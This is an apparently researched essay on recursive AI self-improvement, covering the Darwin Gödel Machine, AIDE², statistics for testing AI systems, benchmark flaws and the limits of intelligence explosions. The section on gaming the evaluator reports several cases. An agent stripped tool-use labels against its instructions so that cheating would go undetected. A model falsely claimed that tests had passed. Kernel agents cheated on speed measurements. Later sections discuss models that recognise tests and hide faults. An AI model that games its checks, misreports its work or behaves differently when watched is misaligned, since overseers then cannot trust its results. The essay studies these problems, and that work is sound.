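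The 20 successful changes gave a total saving of 11 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent each on average. Nobody could have proved in advance which of the 700 changes would work, and an experienced engineer would hardly have had the patience to try them all. But the agent was no better at research afterwards, because none of the changes affected it or its underlying model.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

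The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with benchmark scores. It starts with one coding agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has tools for running commands and editing files. The agent reads the records of its failures, suggests a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version then attempts coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive of possible parents for later versions.

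After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agent had learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts and pick the best. These changes also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5 per cent.

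The archive also keeps agents that score worse than their parents. The best agent's line of descent included two such drops, so a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have ended the line before it produced that agent. A Gödel machine could accept a temporary loss too, but only with a proof that later gains would outweigh it.

To test whether the improved agents had also become better at making improvements, Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison in which the original agent made all the changes. Its gains soon tapered off, and its best SWE-bench score was 39 per cent, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷. That was 11 points lower than when improved agents made the changes, which is some evidence that they were better at modifying code, including their own.

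The evidence is limited because the experiment selected agents for their coding scores and assumed that better coders are better self-improvers. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve. Zhang and colleagues also didn't let the agents change the rules for choosing parents, in order to save computing power. A single run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks.

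### AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², Weco's system in which one research agent rewrites another. The inner agent works on tasks such as training a model or designing an algorithm, with a fixed amount of money to spend on each. The outer agent reads the results and rewrites the inner agent's code. AIDE² keeps the new version only if its average score on hidden data beats the best so far.

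Over eight days, the outer agent made 99 proposals and AIDE² accepted seven. The best inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which human engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four changes. Since every version had the same budget, the gains came from better methods rather than more computing power.

The original agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt. The final agent switches between five strategies, and every five steps it returns to the best attempt with a different strategy. It also sends the model much shorter summaries of earlier work, about 50 times shorter on two benchmarks, which leaves more of the budget for new attempts. On four benchmarks not used in the selection, the final agent did at least as well as the production agent. One involved weather forecasting, unlike any of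 the selection tasks.

Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement, but they use the term loosely. In the main run the production agent proposed every change, so the agent making the improvements stayed the same. To find out whether an improved agent would make a better improver, they ran an "ignition test" of six runs, all starting from the same inner agent. In three runs the outer agent was the best agent from the first 50 steps, and in the other three it was the production agent.

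The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to draw a conclusion. The result still shows that an agent the system designed could do the job without an obvious loss of quality.

卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that Weco has a scale for such claims. At Level 1, self-improvement is more cost-effective than human engineering. Level 2 requires the improved agent to be a better improver, and Level 3 requires progress to keep speeding up on the same budget. Weco claims only Level 1. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey, similarly finds that systems across the wider field can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that no study has established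 that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

### Gaming the evaluator

A system that keeps whatever scores well will also keep changes that exploit a flaw in the scoring. An early example is EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built in 1981 that could modify its own rules of thumb. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) describes one rule that added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something useful. The rule's rating rose almost to the maximum, although it had discovered nothing.

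Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they gave the Darwin Gödel Machine a different goal. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run tests and they had passed, when it had run nothing. The agent's code attached special labels to every real tool use, so the evaluator could detect imitated tool use when those labels appeared in the model's own text.

One agent got the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications, but it had removed the labels, against its instructions, so the evaluator had nothing to find. Another agent scored 1.67 with changes that did reduce the problem, so selecting by highest score alone would have favored the agent that cheated.

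Zhang and colleagues hid the evaluator's code from the agents, and found that the agents cheated more often when it was visible. But its labels were in code the agents could edit. An evaluator is therefore protected from the agents only if everything it depends on is protected too, including the logs it reads.

AIDE² also had a gap of this kind. The scoring script for one task crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent's code includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. That is reassuring, but it also means that a change to the agent could alter how the scoring worked. The patch may explain part of the rise in the grade, though it wouldn't explain the gains on the four outside benchmarks.

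Srikanth and colleagues also measured cheating directly. Agents had to write faster kernels and saw only how fast each one ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into real training programs to see how much of the speedup remained. The original agent cheated in 21 of 38 cases (55 per cent), the final one in 12 (32 per cent), and the production agent in 39 per cent. The drop is encouraging because nobody had selected for honesty, but the sample is small and the final agent still cheated in about a third of cases. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses the same basic method on thousands of runs, comparing the score an agent can see with its results on more realistic tasks.

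This is why AIDE² uses two scores. The inner agent sees a public score while it works, and AIDE² uses a private score to decide whether to keep the new version. The separation isn't perfect, because the outer agent sees the private score of every earlier version and could gradually learn what raises it. Tests on benchmarks not used for selection are therefore much better evidence of improvement than the private score.

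A system that can't change its evaluator can't improve it either. *Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that a loop is truly recursive only if the system also makes its own tests harder without learning to cheat on them, and that no public system does this. This definition is stricter than most, but the limit is real. Once agents score close to the maximum on a test, or find a flaw in it, a person has to write a better one.

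Even an evaluator that no agent can influence gives noisy scores, so an agent may do well by luck. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single false acceptance can derail the search, because every later change then builds on the wrong version.

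## How much testing an unprovable system needs

A laboratory that uses experiments to decide which changes to accept can guard against lucky results by running more tests. To show that a dangerous failure is rare, it needs tens of thousands of trials without such a failure, and it may need as many to show that a new version is slightly better than the old one. These numbers follow from elementary statistics and apply however capable the AI is, although AI can make each trial cheaper.

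### The rule of three

Suppose a laboratory wants to show that its coding agent deletes the wrong files in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. It runs n tasks and sees no such failure. If every task fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this clean result is

(1 − p)^n

The laboratory can reject any value of p that would have given a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

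n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For p = 1/10,000, n is 29,956, or about 30,000 tasks. Conversely, if n trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had.

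At 95 per cent confidence, a system right at the limit would pass only 5 per cent of the time. A system that fails once in 100,000 tasks, ten times better than required, still has a 26 per cent chance of failing the test, because it may fail at least once in 30,000 trials. If the laboratory decides in advance to allow one failure, it needs about 47,000 trials for the same confidence, and the better system then passes 92 per cent of the time.

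The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If the 30,000 tasks are 100 slight variations on each of 300 situations, and the agent behaves the same way in every variation, the laboratory has in effect run only 300 trials, and the limit on the failure rate is 1 in 100. A checker that misses half the failures doubles the number of trials needed. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 allows 100 failures a day in a popular system that does a million tasks a day.

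### Very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI laboratories did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and engineers testing 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

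Engineers had hoped to save time by recording how quickly a program became more reliable as they fixed its bugs, then extrapolating the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program whose chance of failing on any one input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes. But the last of those bugs would cause a failure so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

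Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They imagined a tester who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The tester should expect it to survive another t hours with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the odds of another 1,000 are therefore even, and a tester who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. Someone with good reasons to trust the program can start with a more favourable opinion. But Littlewood and Strigini found that for a 1,000-hour test to support a claim of a million hours, the tester would essentially have to believe the claim already.

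Few people would require a coding agent to fail no more than once in a billion hours, because most of its mistakes are easy to correct. But a model that quietly sabotaged its successor's training even once could affect every later model. A laboratory might reasonably want to limit such failures to a rate too low for testing alone to establish.

### Starting again after each change

The rule of three applies to the version that the laboratory tested. Once engineers change that version, the clean trials are evidence about the new one only if the two behave alike. This is true even of repairs, because a bad fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the software for a long time afterwards.

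Repairs also bring less and less benefit, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average running time between failures rose 3.6-fold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. In some large systems, a further fix was eventually as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

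With ordinary code, engineers can sometimes reuse most of their earlier test results. If they can prove that a change affects only 1 per cent of tasks, they need to retest only those tasks. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate on the affected tasks is at most 1 per cent, so the change adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate. Engineers can't prove such a limit when they retrain a neural network, because retraining can change any of the model's answers. For example, OpenAI's goblins came from a reward meant for a single personality but spread to the others.

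A laboratory that has built ten successors without a serious failure may also cite that record as a reason to expect the eleventh to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, if we start with no opinion about a method, n successes in n attempts give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time, which is 92 per cent after ten. Even this figure assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, whereas a self-improvement loop is meant to make each successor different.

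### Detecting a small gain

Most improvements to an AI system are small, and small improvements are hard to tell from luck. To compare an old version that succeeds in a share p₁ of tasks with a new one that succeeds in p₂, a laboratory needs about this many trials of each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good versions to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, which is called its power. The table shows the result when the old version succeeds half the time.

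| New success rate | Trials of each version |
|---|---|
| 60% | 385 |
| 55% | 1,560 |
| 52% | 9,800 |
| 51% | 39,200 |

Halving the gain to be detected roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, because the gain is squared in the formula. Detecting a one-point rise therefore takes about 39,000 trials per version, or 78,000 in all, and a test of that size still misses one real one-point gain in five.

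Testing both versions on the same tasks greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. Some tasks are easy for both versions and some are too hard for both, so only the tasks that one version solves and the other fails help to tell them apart. If the new version alone solves 5.5 per cent of tasks and the old one alone solves 4.5 per cent, their results differ on 10 per cent. The laboratory then needs only about 7,800 tasks to detect the one-point difference. The reduction is smaller if a model often gives different answers to the same task, since even two runs of the same version would then differ on some tasks.

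Few benchmarks have anywhere near 7,800 tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, has 500. With 10 per cent disagreement, that is enough to reliably detect a gain of about 4 points. Running each task many times makes the comparison on those 500 tasks more precise, but it can't show whether the gain extends to other tasks.

A measure finer than pass or fail can also help. Karpathy's agent compared prediction errors, which are averaged over a lot of text, so it could look for very small gains in runs of a few minutes. This approach suits training efficiency well, but nobody has an equally precise measure of research judgement or honesty.

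### Choosing among many candidates

A system that tries many changes gives luck more chances. Imagine that an agent proposes 20 changes, none of which does anything, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of passing its test anyway. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The laboratory can compensate by requiring stronger evidence for each change. If it accepts each useless change only 0.25 per cent of the time, the chance of any false success among the 20 falls back to about 5 per cent. Detecting a real gain then takes roughly twice as many trials.

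The problem is worse when useful changes are rare, as they were in Karpathy's experiments. If a laboratory tested 20 useful changes and 680 useless ones at the 5 per cent significance level with 80 per cent power, it would accept about 16 useful changes and 34 useless ones, so about two thirds of the changes it accepted would be useless.

Retesting the selected changes on tasks that weren't used to select them removes most of the useless ones. If the laboratory retests the 50 winners to the same standard, about 13 useful changes and 2 useless ones remain. The fresh tasks also give a fairer estimate of the gain, because the top-scoring candidate is usually lucky as well as good. If 20 equally good candidates are each tested on 500 tasks and their chance errors are independent, the top score is on average about 4 percentage points above that candidate's true success rate.

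A held-out test becomes less useful each time the laboratory acts on its results, because doing so favours versions that happen to do well on those particular tasks. This happens even if no agent ever sees the tasks. A long-running loop therefore needs a supply of new tasks as well as the computing power to run them.

### What checking costs in practice

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured how much of the work of self-improvement goes into checking. They gave six kinds of agent a series of tasks and recorded each result before letting the agent learn from it. The underlying model never changed, but some agents could update notes, memories or files of skills, and others could rewrite their harness, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools.

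The tasks were 105 changes to seven software projects and 89 jobs done by typing commands at a terminal. Each kind of agent attempted all of them with two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. The "tax" is the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) that an agent uses to improve itself. Verification is the part of the tax it uses to run old and proposed versions of itself on completed tasks to decide which to keep.

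| Method | What it updates | Average success rate | Total tokens (millions) | Verification's share of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Nothing | 54.5% | 932 | No tax |
| Simple notes | One short note | 59.2% | 951 | 0% |
| ReasoningBank | Memories | 53.6% | 996 | 0% |
| Meta-Harness | Harness | 57.1% | 2,553 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | Files of skills | 55.4% | 3,036 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | Harness | 54.9% | 2,727 | 93.6% |

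Verification accounts for 74.8 to 93.6 per cent of the tax, though people sometimes quote this range as its share of total token use. When the tokens spent on the tasks themselves are included, verification's share is about 48 per cent for Meta-Harness, 54 per cent for EvoSkill and 61 per cent for RRSI. Its share of the money spent may differ again, because providers charge different prices for different kinds of tokens.

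The simple-notes agent revised a single note after every four tasks, using only its failures, and checked nothing. In every setting, it did at least as well as the three token-heavy methods and used about two thirds fewer tokens. The difference in token use is far too large to be luck, but the success rates are less certain. Over all 388 attempts, simple notes solved only eight more tasks than Meta-Harness, and Zhang, Li and Wang ran the tasks in just one order.

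The verification also provided very little information. Meta-Harness and EvoSkill judged each update on the latest four tasks, or on only two in one of the settings, and four tasks are too few to detect a gain of a few points. The study is good evidence that frequent checking takes a lot of resources. Adequate checking would take much more, but the study does not show how much.

Some of the overhead was avoidable. In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to re-score versions it already had and 182 million to do the 89 tasks. The researchers had added this re-scoring when they adapted the method to a stream of tasks. Between 24 and 64 per cent of the overhead, depending on the method, went on changes that no later task used, though simple notes had no such waste. We can learn little from these results about how much computation it takes to test a newly trained model, because no method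 retrained one.

### When the test is wrong

More trials can't correct a faulty test. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published in February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4 per cent of the tasks had serious faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

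In one of them, the model has to make a tool recognise a particular kind of annotation in code. The tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In other tasks, the tests check for features that the description leaves out.

The faulty tasks make up at least 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent. Some models could pass the faulty tasks anyway because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned the software release where the required feature had appeared.

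OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

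Tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stricter tests to 11,041 solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified and rejected 19.8 per cent of them. *TestJack* (2026), which audited other runs in a different way, found that 7.6 per cent of the passes on SWE-bench Verified were wrong, and 29.2 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro. The gap between the two SWE-bench Verified results suggests that the audits are themselves uncertain. The added tests can also be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS researchers had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because they were tied to one solution.

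Random faults of this kind make a real gain harder to detect. If a test rejects 10 per cent of correct solutions and accepts 20 per cent of wrong ones, a one-point gain in ability raises the score by only 0.7 points, and the laboratory needs about 80,000 trials per version to detect it instead of 39,000. A fault that the new version exploits is worse, because it produces a false gain, and extra trials only make the laboratory more confident that the gain is real.

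### Long tasks and slow cycles

A good test of an AI researcher would include projects that take people weeks, but these are expensive to build and run. To measure a time horizon, METR also needs to know how long skilled people take. If three people each completed 100 forty-hour tasks, they would work a total of 12,000 hours, or about six working years.

A suite with only a few long tasks gives very imprecise results for the strongest models. If a model solves five of ten, its true success rate could be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was similarly imprecise. This problem will keep recurring unless testers can build long tasks faster than models become able to solve them.

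Long tasks also make testing slower. With 1,000 copies of an agent running at once, 30,000 two-hour trials take two and a half days, and 30,000 two-week trials take 60 weeks. Agents often finish much faster than people would, but an agent running an experiment that trains a model still has to wait for the training. Even with unlimited computing power, the laboratory has to wait two weeks for the result of a two-week trial.

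If the first tests reveal a fault, the laboratory has to fix it and test again. Three rounds of two-week trials would lengthen a 26-week development cycle to 32 weeks. Under Burtsev's formula, with a reproduction number of 1.2, this would raise the minimum doubling time for a self-amplifying lead from 1.9 years to 2.3. The same six weeks would delay a laboratory on a 13-week cycle proportionally more, lengthening its cycle by nearly half.

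The laboratory could start training the next model while still testing the current one. This saves time if the tests find no faults, but any fault they do find may already have affected the next model's training data or code.

### Models that recognise a test

Every calculation so far assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. But a capable model may notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In the task where GPT-5.2 recalled a release note, the reasoning OpenAI reproduces also includes the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior". The model was only trying to pass a coding test, and nothing suggests that it would have behaved badly otherwise. But a model that reasons about how testers will grade its work could use that reasoning to hide a fault.

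Even a small number of unrecognised tests would limit the damage. Suppose that a model recognises a share q of its tests and always behaves well in those. Its failure rate in tests is then only (1 − q) times the rate in real use, so n clean trials give an upper limit of

3 / [n(1 − q)]

If the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests, 30,000 trials without a failure show only that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. That is ten times the limit the laboratory thought it had established. If the model recognises all of the tests, the trials provide no evidence about how it behaves outside the tests.

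The laboratory doesn't know q, and the model may have no reason to reveal it. Researchers can look in a model's chain of thought for signs that it recognizes a test, but this works less well if training has rewarded reasoning that looks good, as Anthropic and OpenAI both accidentally did. They can also make tests harder to recognize by building them from real work, with the same files, tools and interruptions, but some situations are too dangerous to reproduce realistically.

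### Cheaper tests

A requirement of 30,000 trials may be less demanding than it sounds, because computers can run many tests unattended. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster and cheaper computers had made much more extensive testing possible since their first paper. They also say they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit, because what testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

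With so many cheap trials, however, the main doubt is whether the simulated environment is realistic and the grading program is correct. The audits of SWE-bench show that this doubt is justified for AI. Good evaluators also become more valuable, because a laboratory can reuse a reliable one many times at little extra cost.

AI can also help check the evaluators. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, its agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, while teams of five engineers identified 249. They disagreed most about tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1 per cent. A self-improvement loop is especially likely to exploit that fault, so people should probably still review the tests that decide which changes to keep.

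Scoring fewer candidates also reduces the testing needed. Huxiu describes ELITE, a system that analyses the code of several proposed agents and combines their useful parts without first running each agent on the tasks. It raised a score on SWE-Bench Pro from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent, close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 86.7, in about a ninth of the time. Someone still had to run the benchmark to check whether the final agent was better, and OpenAI considers many of its tasks broken.

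### Release in stages and monitoring

A staged release can provide evidence that no laboratory could practically collect beforehand. The company can use the formula for a tester with no prior opinion to help decide how fast to widen access. By that formula, after 9,000 sessions without a serious failure, the chance of completing another 1,000 without one is 90 per cent. If the company instead doubles the total number of sessions at each stage, the chance of completing the next stage without a serious failure is only 50 per cent.

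These odds are pessimistic for a company with other good evidence that its model is safe. But they explain why a short trial with a few users gives little assurance that a release to millions will be safe. Even a long trial could miss a silent error in a successor's training.

Monitoring can also warn of kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. The number of kinds that have appeared exactly once helps estimate how likely a new kind is. If 30 kinds each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, roughly 1 per cent of further sessions should bring a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on this probability that remains valid however often testers look at the results. An ordinary 95 per cent limit isn't reliable when testers keep checking, because they can stop when the numbers happen to look good.

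The paper tests the method on samples from 4,961 recorded coding sessions, for which the true probability can be calculated. A limit on that probability gives a laboratory a reason to continue testing or stop, but it depends on future users behaving like past ones and on someone recognising each failure.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for training would have to be ready before the laboratory releases the model, because staff may already be using it to help build its successor. It might include the claims that no agent can alter the evaluator, that monitors would detect sabotage, and that the laboratory can always return to an earlier copy. The laboratory could support some of these claims with proofs and others with tests.

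This makes good use of limited evidence, since a laboratory doesn't have to show that a model never misbehaves if it can show that misbehaviour would do little harm. But the argument is only as strong as its assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious calculation that treats any false assumption as a failure:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure if the assumptions hold) + P(an assumption is false)

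If a proof and extensive tests put the first term at 1 in 100,000, but the engineers are only 99 per cent sure that they have described the computer network correctly, the overall limit is just over 1 in 100. Further tests of the model would barely lower that limit, so the engineers should check the network instead.

Several layers of protection can fail together, as when AI reviewers share the same blind spots. If three safeguards each have 300 clean tests, each has a failure rate of at most 1 in 100. If they also fail independently, multiplying the rates gives at most a one in a million chance that all three fail together. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a limit that doesn't assume independence, which for these safeguards is 1 in 300, no better than 900 clean tests of the whole system would give. The true rate may well be closer to one in a million, but to rely on that figure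 the laboratory would need evidence that its safeguards fail for different reasons.

Engineers can respond by relying less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, which never let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed greater safety, designers had to provide it through separate mechanisms. An AI laboratory could likewise assume that its reviewing models will sometimes miss sabotage, and keep its evaluators and earlier models on systems that no agent can change.

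## What could stop improvement from continuing without limit

Testing makes each round of improvement slower and more expensive, but it doesn't obviously stop the rounds from continuing. Good took an intelligence explosion to follow from better machines designing better machines, but a full argument for unlimited self-improvement needs four premises:

1. Better AI systems are better at improving AI systems.
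2. Each gain speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down.
3. No input that research needs stays scarce.
4. Laboratories, or the systems themselves, can reliably recognise improvements.

If all four premises hold at every level of capability, improvement keeps speeding up forever. All the evidence, though, comes from systems at or below today's level, so it can show that a premise holds now, but not that it will still hold for a system a thousand times more capable.

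### Better at what

Better models clearly do some research tasks better, such as speeding up training code, but a system can improve at these without improving at research in general. Salvaggio attributes many recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. He accepts that the gains are real but sees no reason to assume they extend to everything self-improvement requires. No program can check whether a research question was worth asking. He also points out that a group of agents usually consists of copies of one model, which tend to converge on the same ideas, whereas self-amplifying improvement needs variety.

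Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities makes this objection more precise. Growth in broad capabilities could slow while algorithms improve faster and faster. Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 15 per cent, but reduces the effect of further efficiency gains on broad capabilities by 19 per cent. Growth in broad capabilities then slows by about 7 per cent with each doubling, because 1.15 × 0.81 is about 0.93. This could happen if making models larger were enough for them to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but a lack of data limited them in other practical work.

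Narrow progress could also improve other abilities. A system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use, which would help with almost everything. Nobody knows how likely such a discovery is. The first premise is therefore well supported for work that a program can check, but has much less evidence elsewhere.

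### Harder problems

Research usually gets harder as a field advances. Bloom and colleagues (2020) found this in older industries, and estimates by Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) suggest the same for software and AI algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite all three as historical evidence.

These estimates leave out AI's own contribution to research, so they don't refute the second premise. They show that past discoveries alone don't make progress speed up. AI has to make up the difference for the loop to cross the threshold for self-amplification, and it would have to keep doing so, however hard the problems became, for improvement to continue without limit.

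Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but the speedup levelled off after METR had spent a few thousand dollars on the agents and their GPUs. Interviews with human contributors suggested that people's labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speedup. The agents' result comes from a single run, and laboratories have released stronger models since METR published it in July.

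Cunningham and Shetty compare this pattern to picking apples, where the fruit within reach soon runs out. If they are right, running more copies of the same model will not sustain improvement for long. The laboratory would need a more capable model, which takes a full development cycle to build.

Burtsev works out what happens if the supply of discoveries is finite. In this version of his model, hardness rises as capability, x, approaches a frontier, X:

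hardness = β / (X − x)

Here β sets how steeply the difficulty rises. Difficulty grows without bound near the frontier, so the reproduction number must fall below 1 and then towards zero unless AI's contribution also grows without bound.

For example, suppose β is 2, the frontier is at 1, and closure × gain stays at 3. The reproduction number is then 3 × (1 − x) / 2. It starts at 1.5, falls to 1 a third of the way to the frontier, and is 0.3 when x reaches 0.8. The loop therefore amplifies improvements over the first third of the distance and damps them after that.

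Burtsev treats this frontier as the limit of one way of building AI, which a new architecture or training method could move. If a breakthrough moved the frontier from 1 to 2 when x was 0.8, the reproduction number would rise from 0.3 to 1.8 and the loop would amplify again. Progress might then come in bursts, with slower periods between breakthroughs.

### Growth spurts

Bursts can also occur without a breakthrough, because AI helps with some parts of training more than others. Cunningham and colleagues call these growth spurts. They expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with work whose results take many, such as designing a new network.

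A spurt may end because the part that AI improves has little room left for improvement. If a kernel already achieves 50 per cent of a chip's theoretical maximum output, even a perfect kernel can only double that output. If that doubled the efficiency of the entire training run, it would add about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year. Other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or more and may still have much room to improve.

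A spurt can also end because the parts that AI doesn't improve come to dominate the cost. Suppose training requires two computations costing $50 million each. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Even if AI makes it free, the total is still $50 million, so overall efficiency can at most double until the other computation improves too.

A temporary speedup can look exactly like the start of unlimited improvement until it ends. The doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic could be either.

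### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law applies the same arithmetic to research time. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI makes 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast, the work as a whole gets done 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast. Even if AI does that 80 per cent instantly, the work as a whole gets done only 5 times as fast.

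After the tenfold speedup, a project that used to take ten days takes 2.8, including 2 days for the part that AI did not speed up. Doubling the speed of AI's part again would save 0.4 days, while halving the time for the other part would save a full day. A laboratory therefore benefits increasingly from work on its bottlenecks. Anthropic thinks that finding and fixing them may become the most important skill an organisation can have.

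Human judgement is the most obvious candidate for the part of the work that stays slow, but AI may take over more of it. Under Amdahl's law, if AI does 80 per cent of the work, the whole process can become at most 5 times faster, however fast the AI is. That limit rises to 10 times at 90 per cent and 100 times at 99 per cent. Each limit applies only to a particular division of work between people and AI, and that division has already changed a lot.

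Anthropic also argues that its evidence implies compounding acceleration even if Claude never acquires good research taste. People would concentrate on setting directions, which Anthropic puts at a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest. Amdahl's law supports a weaker conclusion. If people do 5 per cent of the work and get no faster at it, research can become at most 20 times as fast. To exceed that limit, people would have to spend less time on each decision or let AI make some of them.

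Even if AI eventually made all the decisions, Anthropic expects that computing power and how quickly AI finds ways to use it more efficiently would still limit the pace of improvement.

### Computing power for experiments

According to Tadepalli (2026) in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, AI research needs both researchers to come up with experiments worth running and computing power to find out which of their ideas work. Where self-improvement leads depends heavily on how far one can replace the other.

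Greenblatt's formula for the pace of research assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. A more general formula, with the same weights for labour and computing power, allows other values:

pace = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ is 1 − 1/elasticity. The table shows how much faster research becomes if AI multiplies labour while computing power for experiments stays the same.

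| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |
| 1 | 3.5 times as fast | 45 times as fast |
| 2 | 4.8 times as fast | 318 times as fast |

The three cases are fairly close with ten times the labour, and anyone measuring a real laboratory could easily confuse them. With a thousand times the labour, the first has nearly reached its limit of 2.2, while the other two have no limit. A laboratory's experience so far may therefore be a poor guide to how it would fare with far more AI labour.

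Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and add that nobody knows whether laboratories will need more computing power for experiments as their training runs grow. If researchers can trust a result only after testing it at nearly full scale, each generation of experiments will need more computing power than the last.

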